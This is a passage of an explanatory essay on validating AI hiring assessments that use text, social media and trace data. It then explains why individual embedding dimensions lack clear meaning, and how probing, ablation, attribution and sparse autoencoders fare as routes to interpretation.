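How far experts can judge the features depends on how the software extracts them. *A review of text analysis in human resource management research* (Campion & Campion, 2025) examined 583 articles, 258 of which turned text into scores for a predictive model. The simplest automated method it covers is a dictionary, a list of words whose frequency in a text stands for some characteristic. An agent can read a dictionary for patience and object that the word "patient" would give former nurses points for mentioning the people they treated. Supervised learning fits a scoring rule to a training target, so a reviewer has to examine the target as well as the words. Unsupervised learning groups words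 that tend to occur together, and a researcher decides afterwards what each group means. A neural network's embedding represents a text as numbers that don't have even these assigned meanings.

Many employers can review an assessment's questions and scores, but not how the vendor turns answers into scores. Tippins and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments, which found that most were not very open about their practices.

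### What 278 hours of expert review would buy

Ten experts who spend 20 seconds on each of the twenty items in the complaint test need 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes of expert time in total. The same vote on the interview model's features takes

5,000 features × 10 experts × 20 seconds = 1,000,000 seconds

or about 278 hours, nearly 28 hours for each expert. A large company could afford this, but the votes might not mean anything. An agent who has calmed thousands of callers has no special knowledge of whether a pitch of 180 hertz in the second answer is essential to the job.

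If ten experts decided by coin toss, they would reach the exact minimum in Lawshe's method 1.1% of the time, so about 54 of the 5,000 features would pass. The result could be worse if the experts shared a folk theory, for example that calm people have low voices. They would then agree on hundreds of features, and their agreement would look like evidence that those features are relevant.

Landers and colleagues suggest avoiding part of the problem by looking for content evidence in the theory behind meaningful groups of variables rather than in each variable separately. They work mainly with mouse movements, where the numbers are even larger. A system that records the cursor's position 60 times a second collects 36,000 observations per person in ten minutes. A single position reveals almost nothing about a person, but once software has aggregated the positions, the speed and angle at which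 people move between relevant objects on the screen may reflect real differences between them.

The panel would need about as long to review twenty groups as twenty test items. However, agents have the expertise for only half of this task. They can say whether the work requires quick decisions, but only someone who studies cognition can say whether a direct mouse path indicates a quick decision. The argument from job to test therefore needs an additional step, which Landers and colleagues describe as work in its early stages.

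### The same standards, weaker evidence

SIOP has not set easier rules for these tools. In 2023 it followed its statement on artificial intelligence with longer recommendations. Testimony on the website of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, describes the recommendations as a supplement to the Principles that explains how professional requirements for employment tests apply to AI-based assessments. An employer should therefore look for the same kinds of evidence as for the complaint test, although some kinds carry over to text and trace data much better than others.

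Text and trace data weaken content evidence more than the other usual checks. According to Tippins and colleagues, developers of AI-based tests often don't use content evidence at all, or use it only to supplement a criterion-related study. Van Iddekinge and colleagues explain that Facebook is a particularly hard case because content evidence is stronger when a procedure has applicants do things that resemble the job, and people use Facebook to socialise, not to apply for a particular job.

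Response processes are nearly as hard to study. An applicant can explain why they chose a particular reply to a written complaint on a test, but they probably won't have noticed that their pitch rose during an interview answer. They may have been nervous, had a cold or used a cheap microphone. Applicants can explain why they wrote a social media post, but they were usually writing for a purpose unrelated to the job, such as amusing their friends.

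Internal structure can mislead because features often correlate for mechanical reasons. Longer answers, for example, have more words, more sentences and more seconds of speech. Landers and colleagues add that single pieces of trace data relate only very weakly to any trait, and that questionnaires usually rely on random errors canceling out across items, an assumption that often doesn't apply to trace data in any obvious way. Checking single items for fairness also becomes unreliable at this scale. If the company tests 5,000 features for group differences at the 5% level, it should expect about 250 false alarms.

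Of the usual checks, relations to other variables work best for these data, because developers can correlate scores with supervisor ratings as easily for clicks as for test items. But having so many variables gives developers many chances to find a correlation. Tippins and colleagues contrast traditional studies, which might have 30 people for every variable, with studies that have 30 variables for every person. They imagine a model that favors sales applicants who took theology courses. In another example, work experience at employers A, B and C predicts performance, but experience at D, E and F, in the same business, does not. Such a pattern may hold in new data even though nobody can explain it, and without an explanation nobody can tell when it will stop working. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether employers need to know why a predictor works.

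Convergent and discriminant evidence would help here, but trace data tend to mix characteristics. Tippins and colleagues point out that extraverted applicants may say more, and so use more of the keywords that an algorithm scores as signs of verbal skill or intelligence. A developer who wants to measure intelligence should therefore report how scores correlate with talkativeness as well as with an intelligence test.

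SIOP's criteria also include consistency on reassessment, but scores based on posts can pass that check too easily. If the company scores an applicant's profile today and again next week, it will get nearly the same result, because nearly all the posts will be the same. A fairer check would score two separate sets of posts, such as those from odd and even months.

### Missing, uneven and unstable data

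Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020), in *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, recorded what employers can find on Facebook. They recruited 266 American job seekers through a survey firm and coded the public part of each person's site. Two people independently coded nearly every site.

| Information on the site | Share of job seekers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 100% |
| Race or ethnicity | 100% |
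| Education | 57% |
| Profanity | 51% |
| Religion | 41% |
| Work experience | 41% |
| Alcohol use, shown or suggested | 26% |
| Work-related training or skills | 5% |

The sites always revealed gender and race, which American employers generally may not use, and almost never mentioned training or skills. A score based on these pages therefore risks both contamination and deficiency. Deleting the fields for gender and race doesn't remove the contamination, because photos, names and interests carry much of the same information.

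A missing entry is not evidence that a person lacks a skill. Someone who doesn't list a training course on Facebook may have taken ten. A developer who fills each gap with zero assumes the person lacks the skill, and one who fills it with the average assumes the person is average.

Even where everyone has some data, the amounts differ. Suppose the company scores skill in explaining from people's posts, and one post has a reliability of 0.05 as a measure of it. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten posts have a reliability of 0.34 and a hundred posts 0.84. Now take two equally skilled groups of applicants, one with ten posts each and the other with a hundred. The company invites everyone whose score is at least one standard deviation above average on the scale of true skill, a level that 16% of each group really reach. With normally distributed skill and errors, these are the shares who get invited:

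| Scoring method | Applicants with 10 posts | Applicants with 100 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the posts | 28% | 18% |
| Average moved towards the mean to allow for unreliability | 4% | 14% |

The plain average favours people with few posts, because their scores vary widely and some are high by chance. The adjusted average is the better forecast for each person, but it puts almost everyone with few posts in the middle, so they don't get invited. The number of posts strongly affects the outcome under either method, although it may reflect only age, free time or caution about privacy. The complaint test avoids this problem because every applicant answers twenty items.

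The source of the data can also change without notice. If a model deducts two points for every click an applicant makes on the company's careers site, and a redesign removes five clicks, everyone's score goes up by ten, and some people who would have missed a cut-off last month now pass it. Mouse clicks and phone taps may not be comparable either. Landers and colleagues add that programmers often collect trace data to find bugs, so the logs may lack what a psychologist needs. For example, a log may not separate the pages of a personality questionnaire from those of an ability test. If the clock records whole seconds but the system samples 30 times a second, thirty successive positions will have the same timestamp.

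Many vendors recommend refreshing their algorithms frequently, sometimes after every applicant, according to Tippins and colleagues. A refresh may reflect a real change in the job or only quirks of the latest sample. In either case, an applicant who qualified on Monday might not qualify with the same record on Friday, and the technical report that supported Monday's score is out of date. At a minimum, a company should keep the version of the model that produced each score, or it will be unable to explain its decisions later.

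### What recruiters learn from Facebook

Van Iddekinge and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether profiles help employers choose whom to hire. They saved the Facebook profiles of 416 students at a large American university who were looking for jobs or about to start one. Then 86 recruiters from various organisations each reviewed about five profiles, without seeing a résumé, and rated the students on general suitability and ten KSAOs, including dependability, intelligence and written communication. Supervisors later rated the job performance of 142 of the students.

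The table shows correlations with overall performance, corrected for unreliability in the supervisors' ratings:

| Predictor | Correlation with overall job performance |
|---|---|
| Recruiters' suitability rating | −.08 |
| Recruiters' average KSAO rating | −.14 |
| Self-reported score on the ACT, a college admission test | .23 |
| Extraversion questionnaire | .25 |
| Self-efficacy questionnaire (confidence in one's abilities) | .31 |

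The last three rows show that the supervisors' ratings were predictable. The 95% confidence interval for suitability runs from −.25 to .09, so the study is fairly good evidence against even a modest benefit from this kind of rating. These ratings also had almost no relation to whether people later left their jobs.

The recruiters gave White students higher suitability ratings than Black and Hispanic students, by about a third of a standard deviation, and rated women higher than men by a similar amount. The comparison with Black students involves only 29 people, so the size of that difference is uncertain. Of 36 low-rated profiles the researchers examined, 19 contained profanity, 17 had photos of parties or drinking, and 13 belonged to people who had traditionally non-White names or were clearly not White.

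The failure may be partly due to the recruiters rather than the Facebook profiles. When a second recruiter rated 90 of the profiles, the interrater reliability for suitability was only 0.23. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 with performance would shrink to about 0.24 (0.5 × √0.23). Recruiters might do better with planned scales and training, as interviewers do.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with 81 job seekers from the same earlier data collection. Eighteen recruiters gave each profile a single overall rating in their own way. Another 42 took a 20-minute course on ignoring irrelevant information and avoiding common errors. They then spent 15 minutes on each profile and rated five characteristics, such as integrity and stress tolerance, on scales with examples of behaviour. Two of these recruiters rated each job seeker.

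Structured ratings did not predict job performance better than unstructured ones. The unstructured ratings correlated at .07 with how well people later performed their assigned tasks, and the structured ratings at −.06. The correlations with helping colleagues and similar extra efforts were −.01 and −.22, respectively. Even when averaged across two trained recruiters, the ratings had a low reliability of .46, and the ratings of the five characteristics largely reflected one general impression.

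With 81 people, the correlation of −.06 has a confidence interval from about −.27 to .16, so a small benefit remains possible. Neither study began with a job analysis for a particular job, and the recruiters didn't work for the organisations that later employed the students. A narrower search might do better, such as looking for writing samples from applicants to a writing job. But these studies don't support looking through profiles for a general idea of someone's character, which is how many employers use profiles.

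### Traits from Likes, ability from clicks

A model can apply the same procedure to every profile and find patterns across thousands of people that a recruiter would miss. In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, meaning the pages, products and public figures each person had endorsed with a click. They condensed the Likes into 100 components and used these to predict questionnaire scores. The correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from .29 for conscientiousness to .43 for openness to experience, and the correlation for an intelligence test was .39. Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that a model's predictions from Likes correlated .56 on average with people's own personality ratings, compared with .49 for a Facebook friend's ratings.

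A 2018 meta-analysis by Azucar, Marengo and Settanni found similar relations across several kinds of social media data, with average correlations ranging from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. These records clearly contain information about personality, but how an expert could use it is less clear. One of the best predictors of high intelligence in the 2013 study was a Like for curly fries, which no panel would call essential to any job. Contamination is also a realistic concern, because the Likes in that study distinguished Black from white users with 95% accuracy.

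A score that predicts a trait may also predict job performance only weakly. Suppose a score based on Likes correlates at 0.35 with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with job performance. If the trait is the only link between Likes and performance, the score will correlate with performance at 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07. A study would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues had 142. The promising results on personality are therefore compatible with the poor results on job performance. An employer who wants to measure conscientiousness would learn more from a questionnaire.

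Access to Likes also proved unreliable. In 2018, Facebook restricted outside apps' access to user data after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused it. Any employer who had built a hiring model on Likes would have had to build a new one.

Clicks within an assessment are more promising because someone designed the task that produces them. Auer, Mersy and colleagues (2021), in *Using machine learning to model trace behavioral data from a game-based assessment*, reused the logs of a game built to measure general cognitive ability. Landers and colleagues report that a model trained on these logs accounted for 43% of the variance in measured ability, a correlation of about 0.66. That correlation is strong for by-product data, but too weak for a company to treat the two scores as equivalent.

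The trace model also predicted an outside criterion slightly better than the ability measure did. Landers and colleagues suggest that the traces may measure ability better than the original test, or may reflect something in addition to ability. If that something is persistence, a company might welcome it, but if it is experience with video games, it is contamination for most jobs. The better prediction alone doesn't show which it is. The data also came from a convenience sample, which probably had a narrower range of ability than a mixed pool of applicants.

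### Are incidental records harder to fake?

The best argument for trace data is that applicants haven't prepared it for the employer. Anyone can tick "strongly agree" beside "I stay calm under pressure", and an applicant who wants the job has a reason to. A post written for friends three years ago wasn't meant to win a job. Zhang and colleagues connect this argument with signalling theory, which deals with how people judge claims that others have an interest in exaggerating. On this view, a social media page may be a more honest signal than a résumé or an interview.

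This is partly true, but people also manage their image in front of friends. Van Iddekinge and colleagues note that users may embellish their experience and achievements online. Applicants are also honest only as long as they don't know that anyone is scoring them. Zhang and colleagues found that recruiters gave lower ratings to profiles with profanity, sexual content or substance use, and they advise job seekers to consider cleaning up their pages. Once enough job seekers do so, a clean page mainly shows that its owner knew to clean it up.

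Models that predict personality from Likes also depend on self-reports, because they are trained to predict people's questionnaire answers. The volunteers who gave those answers were not applying for jobs and had little reason to lie, so their answers are a better training target than applicants' answers would be. But where volunteers are mistaken about themselves, the model will still learn their mistakes.

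Unobtrusive records also did worse at predicting job performance in the study by Van Iddekinge and colleagues. A short self-efficacy questionnaire predicted performance at .31, while recruiters' ratings of Facebook profiles predicted nothing useful. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students filled in the questionnaire for research and no job depended on their answers. But it does show that a measure people could easily fake may still be more useful than a record they never meant an employer to see.

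Clicks in an ability game are probably the hardest of these data to fake, because an applicant can't easily solve a difficult puzzle faster than their ability allows, whereas they can simply delete a post. But clicks may also be slow because the applicant has a tremor or is using a laptop's trackpad.

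## Why a single embedding dimension has no clear meaning

### Features a person can read

A call-centre agent has no special knowledge of vocal pitch, but can judge words. Suppose an applicant answers the question about an angry customer with "I let her finish, then I explained the charge and corrected the bill." The simplest features of this answer are word counts, such as two uses of "I" and one of "explained". A panel can read the list of words a model counts, see each word's weight, and object to any of them.

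The best-known dictionary program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), reports the percentage of a text's words that belong to categories such as first-person pronouns or negative emotion. In the answer above, 15% of the words (2 of 13) are first-person singular pronouns. If the telephone company writes its own category for billing, the agents can rate the category's relevance and then review its entries. They might remove "charge", because it also matches when applicants say they were "in charge" of something, and add "direct debit", which callers often mention.

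A topic model groups words that occur together into topics and estimates each topic's share of each text. An agent who sees "refund, bill, credit, account, overcharged" would call the topic billing. One who sees "captain, season, coach, team, won" would probably call it sport and reject it. The top five words are only a small part of the topic, so the panel should also read a few answers in which the topic has a large share.

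A rating of any of these features refers to something definite, because the same words count for every applicant. But the features mostly ignore context. "I never explained the charge" earns the same credit for "explained" as the good answer does. Embeddings handle such differences much better, which is a large part of their appeal.

### How an answer becomes 1,024 numbers

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into an embedding. According to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), developers usually start from a language model already trained on a large body of text. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a *vector*, or list of numbers, for each one. A pooling step then combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text.

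*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models. The developers produce an embedding by averaging the token vectors from the network's last layer and rescaling the result to a length of 1. The number of dimensions is the width of that layer, so nobody chose it to match a list of concepts.

The developers then train the network further on pairs of texts that belong together, about 1.2 million of them in this case. The training compares vectors by their *inner product*, which multiplies them position by position and adds up the results: a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … For vectors of length 1, this equals their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, appears in *GRACE* (2025) in essentially this form:

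loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is a text's similarity to its partner, each s⁻ is its similarity to an unrelated text, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.5, a partner similarity of 0.8, and similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two unrelated texts, the loss is 0.48. Raising the partner similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.41. Training makes many small adjustments of this kind.

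What the encoder learns depends on the training pairs. In *Neurograf v1*, the unrelated texts are the other texts in the same training batch, which are generally about other subjects. This stage therefore does much more to train the network to separate a billing complaint from a football report than to separate a clear explanation of a bill from a muddled one.

For hiring, the company runs the trained encoder on a transcript of each of the five interview answers. If each embedding has 1,024 dimensions, joining the five gives 5,120 features per applicant, and the company then fits a model with a weight for each feature. Other tools compare a résumé's embedding directly with a job advert's, without fitting weights. Encoders for recordings produce similar lists of numbers from sound or video.

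### Turning the axes

Two applicants with two-dimensional embeddings are two points on a sheet of graph paper. If the developer turns both points by the same angle around the origin, the distances between them and the angle they make with the origin stay the same. Only the readings on the two axes change. In more dimensions, the equivalent operation is to multiply every vector by an orthogonal matrix R, which is one that satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For any vectors a and b,

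(Ra)·(Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb = a·b

The training loss depends on the embeddings only through inner products, so an encoder and its rotated copy have exactly the same loss on every batch. This remains true with pooling, because the average of rotated vectors is the rotated average, and a rotation leaves a vector of length 1 at length 1. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) makes the related point that, for embeddings of single words, measures based on cosine similarity don't change after any rotation or uniform rescaling. The loss is therefore the same whether or not the axes are rotated so that a single dimension, such as dimension 212, represents patience.

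The same algebra applies to a weighted-sum hiring score. If x is an applicant's embedding and w is the list of weights, then (Rx)·(Rw) = x·w. Take two applicants, a weight of 0.5 on the first dimension and 0.2 on the second, and a rotation of 45 degrees:

| | Original axes | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Applicant B | (1, 2) | (−0.71, 2.12) |
| Weights | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.21, 0.49) |
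| Score of A | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Score of B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the original axes, the first dimension has more than twice the weight of the second, so a vendor might describe it as the main driver of the score. After the rotation, the second dimension has more than twice the weight of the first. Applicant B is ahead of applicant A on the second dimension before the rotation, but behind on both dimensions after it. The model and the applicants are still the same, and the company would make the same decision.

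Rotating the axes by a different angle can align the first axis with the weights. The weights then become (0.54, 0), and the vendor could truthfully report that the model uses a single dimension. But that dimension would carry the same information as the hiring score, so a panel would learn nothing new about the score from the report.

*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for models that learn embeddings and a prediction layer together, and concludes that interpretation should focus on predictive performance and structural relationships rather than coordinate values. Embeddings still contain a lot of information. Rotating them changes their coordinate values but not which answers lie near each other or which applicants score higher.

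### Ridge, lasso and the choice of axes

The rotated weights in the table came from turning the old ones. A developer who fitted the model afresh to the rotated data might, in principle, get a different model. With more features than people, developers usually add a penalty for large weights, and the type of penalty decides the matter. *Ridge regression* minimises the squared prediction errors plus λ(w₁² + w₂² + …), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Lasso* replaces the squares with absolute values, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). For the example, the two penalties (leaving out λ) are:

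| Axes | Weights | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (0.21, 0.49) | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| First axis lined up with the weights | (0.54, 0) | 0.29 | 0.54 |

The ridge penalty is the squared length of the weight vector, and a rotation doesn't change length. If w is the best solution for the original data, then Rw has the same errors and the same penalty on the rotated data, so it is the best solution there. Every applicant gets the same score before and after the rotation. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves this for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, with a squared penalty. It adds that neural networks trained in the usual way share the property if their starting weights are random and equally likely to point in any direction. Models with lasso-type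 penalties do not share it, and neither do decision trees that split on one feature at a time.

Lasso tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so it seems to find the dimensions that matter. It works very well when a few features hold the relevant information. In one of Ng's experiments, with 100 training examples and one relevant feature among as many as 1,000, the lasso-type model's error stayed very low, while the error of the model with the squared penalty approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

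With word counts, a few words may matter and the rest may not. There is no similar reason to expect the relevant information in an embedding to lie along a few of its axes. If lasso keeps 40 of 1,024 dimensions, it would keep a different set and give somewhat different scores with a rotated copy of the same encoder. The 40 dimensions reflect a fit to one set of axes, and a review panel could interpret them no better than all 1,024. Ridge also loses its invariance to rotation if the developer first rescales each dimension to the same spread, as many do. But a method's dependence on the axes does not give them meaning.

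### More concepts than dimensions

A network may store more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. If it does, the developer cannot solve the problem by rotating the axes, because there are too few axes to give each concept its own.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover the features. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The features then overlap, but this causes little harm as long as they rarely occur together.

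Here is what such a pentagon would look like if an encoder with two dimensions stored five concepts from interview answers:

| Concept present in the answer | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Billing | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Football | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Formal tone | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Nursing | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A value of −0.81 on the first dimension could come from football or from a formal tone. A former nurse's description of a dispute over a hospital bill gets (0.62, 0), the sum of the rows for billing and nursing, but a weak apology could get the same values. Rotating the axes won't help, because there are five directions and only two axes.

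Real embeddings have far more dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlaps between concepts can therefore be small, although there are many of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical models in which a text can contain up to k of the stored concepts at once. In these models, the number of dimensions needed to recover every such combination with a single linear formula grows almost as fast as k². A weighted-sum hiring score is a linear formula, so even one meant to measure apologies will usually be slightly affected by other content.

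Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their small networks to large ones. The argument that superposition occurs in an encoder an employer would use is therefore less direct than the argument from rotation, which follows from algebra.

### Some axes are unusual

The algebra covers the loss, but training involves more than the loss, and the axes of real networks differ from one another. *BERT Busters* (2021) found a few *outlier dimensions* in BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and in related models. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters but significantly damaged its performance. If every set of axes were equally likely, a strong signal would normally be spread over many dimensions rather than concentrated in a few.

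Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outlier dimensions in a language model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of them out of 1,280 dimensions. When the researchers rotated the finished model's internal vectors and adjusted its other weights to match, the model performed almost exactly as well. Models trained with random rotations built in also did as well as the original, so the special axes were evidently not necessary. The researchers tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, a popular training procedure that scales each parameter's adjustment separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions.

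Later work supports this explanation. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small replication on the forum LessWrong, found no special axes after replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a language model with 1.4 billion parameters that was trained on a trillion tokens without developing extreme outliers, because of a different optimiser and two other changes.

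A dimension that is a side effect of the optimiser could still have a clear meaning. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models and found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in each. Setting them to zero cut one model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 49.9% to 32.2%, whereas removing the same number of random dimensions barely changed it. With only the outlier dimensions kept, most models mainly predicted a few very common words, and one of them predicted "the" for about 15,000 of 50,000 texts. Two of the eight models hardly used their outlier dimensions.

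A few dimensions have a describable function, which is to favour words like "the" and "in". An agent could understand this function but would rate it irrelevant to calming customers. The finding also doesn't help anyone interpret the thousands of ordinary dimensions in each model.

Some encoders also order their dimensions through *Matryoshka* training, in which the developer applies the loss to shortened versions of the vector as well as the full one, so that the first part works by itself. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) notes that Gemini Embedding and Qwen3-Embedding both use this method. Suppose the full vector has 1,024 dimensions and the shortened versions keep the first 256 and 512. A rotation that mixes dimension 10 with dimension 900 would change the loss, but a rotation within dimensions 1 to 256, 257 to 512, or 513 to 1,024 would not. The order therefore shows roughly how much a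 block of dimensions contributes, but not what any single dimension means.

### Naming a dimension from its top texts

The most natural way to interpret a dimension is to read the texts that score highest on it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to more than 600,000 sentences from four collections. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for dimension 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people pulling objects out of bags and pockets.

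The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single dimensions, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. People can find a convincing theme in almost any direction because neighbouring texts in an embedding tend to be alike. The study covered only 25 dimensions and 33 random directions, so there could still be a modest difference between the two, but the results give no evidence that single dimensions are more meaningful than random directions.

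Ten agents who read the ten top answers for dimension 212 might therefore agree that it measures apologising, and be right about those answers, but their rating would cover only what they read. Applicants for the company's sales line give answers about other things and could score high on the same dimension for another reason.

### Removing a dimension to see what changes

Ablation means switching off part of a model and observing the effect. In the example with two applicants, setting the first dimension to zero leaves A with 0.2 and B with 0.4, so B overtakes A and the dimension looks decisive. After the 45-degree rotation, removing the first dimension leaves A with 1.4 and B with 1.05, so A still ranks ahead of B and the first dimension no longer looks decisive, even though the model is the same.

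Large embeddings are also highly redundant. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* cites a study in which randomly removing up to half of an embedding's dimensions only slightly reduced performance on search and classification. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that two encoders lost very little classification accuracy when cut to 8 dimensions, 0.2% of the original number. If patience had its own dimension, a cut of this size would nearly always remove it. These results suggest that information is spread across many dimensions, at least for the broad distinctions that such classification tasks involve.

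Ablation can measure how much a model depends on a direction in the embedding, but an expert still needs to know what that direction represents. Ablation becomes useful after another method has found a direction and identified what it represents.

### Probing for a named characteristic

Probing starts with a named quality and looks for a direction in the embeddings that corresponds to it. Suppose agents read 400 past answers and mark those in which the applicant explained something clearly. A developer then fits a simple model that predicts the marks from the embeddings. The model's weights give a direction, p, along which clear explanation increases, and the developer can compare p with the weights of the hiring score.

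In the two-dimensional example, suppose explanations get clearer along the direction p = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The inner product of p with the weights w = (0.5, 0.2) is 0.46, so the score rises as explanations get clearer. The cosine between p and w is 0.85. If the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, 0.85 squared, or 73%, of the variance in hiring scores comes from p, and the other 27% comes from elsewhere. Rotating the embedding space turns p and w together, so none of these figures change.

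With 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be far beyond chance, but the named characteristic would account for only 9% of the variance in scores. A vendor who reports that its score is "associated with clear explanation" could be referring to either the comparison with chance or the share of variance.

A probe finds whatever predicts the marks. If clear explanations also tend to be long, p may partly measure length, so the developer should check whether it still predicts the marks among answers of equal length. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence because it shows that a network's vectors contain some information, not that the network uses it. For a weighted-sum hiring score, comparing p with w provides part of the missing evidence about use. A more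 complicated scoring model would need an experiment, such as removing the direction and measuring how scores change.

This method gives an expert something familiar to rate: a defined characteristic and a set of marked examples. A favourable rating applies to that characteristic, and applies to the hiring score only to the extent that the score tracks the probe's output.

### Tracing a score back to words

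Attribution methods identify which words in a text moved the score, without interpreting the embedding. The simplest method deletes a word or phrase and scores the answer again. Suppose deleting "explained the charge" lowers an applicant's score from 71 to 64, and deleting "her" lowers it from 71 to 66. The agents can judge whether those words should affect the score, and they would question why a customer's gender changes it by five points.

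Because the method compares texts with scores, rotating the embedding does not change the result. The effects of single words don't add up, though. If an answer contains two apologies, deleting either one may leave its score unchanged, while deleting both lowers it by eight points. Deletion also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and how the model scores these may be weak evidence of how it scores normal ones.

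Each result applies to only one answer. A word that helps one applicant may hurt another in a different context, so a list of approved words wouldn't describe the scoring rule. If the panel reviews 200 answers chosen at random, it can estimate how often irrelevant words make a large difference. The panel would be rating the model's behaviour on a sample, and the company would need a new sample after each update.

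### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo superposition. It is a second, smaller network that re-expresses each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a long list. *Position* (2025), which contains a primer on the method, explains the idea behind it: a large collection of texts may involve very many concepts, but a single sentence usually involves only a few. In symbols,

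x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + leftover

Each d is a direction the autoencoder learned, each z measures how strongly that direction is present in this text, and b is a constant vector. Training keeps the leftover small, and either a penalty on the z's or a fixed limit on how many can be active keeps nearly all of them at zero.

For a hiring score, this has a convenient consequence. Taking the inner product of both sides with w splits the score exactly:

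w·x = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·leftover

When an applicant's score is a weighted sum of features, each active feature adds or subtracts a known amount. If an expert can name the features, the company can show that an applicant gained three points for explaining a charge and lost two for mentioning football. With a more complicated model, the company could only estimate how much each feature contributed.

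The names given to autoencoder features can look very good. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on sentence embeddings. Its examples include features for reviews of songs and albums, for places badly hit by storms, and for the punk band the Ramones. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool that shows which texts activate a feature and how the feature relates to a classifier's predictions and errors. Users can also enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. An agent could test a feature named "patience" this way with a few invented answers, which is a stronger check than reading the ten texts that activate it most.

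The harder problem is that the features may change if the developer trains the autoencoder again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeated the training on the same data and changed only the random starting weights. For a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, two runs shared only 30% of their features. For a smaller autoencoder on a smaller model, two runs shared 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of the features appeared in only one run. Some of these one-off features had clear and accurate descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases.

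Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran the training 96 times on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. They counted a feature as recurring when another run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The result depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

| Type of autoencoder | Variance in the vectors it reproduces | Features that recur almost always | Features that recur almost never |
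|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of the z's | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Fixed limit of 64 active features | 89% | 52% | 10% |

"Almost always" means in at least 95% of the other runs, and "almost never" means in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and definitions of a match, and Paulo and Belrose also found that larger autoencoders overlap less. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the features that disappear matter less for reconstructing the vectors and tend to respond to superficial details such as capital letters or word fragments. Together, the unstable features of one run cover much the same region of the space as those of another, so the autoencoders seem to divide the same information in different ways. Both studies used vectors for single tokens inside language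 models, so the percentages may differ for embeddings of whole answers.

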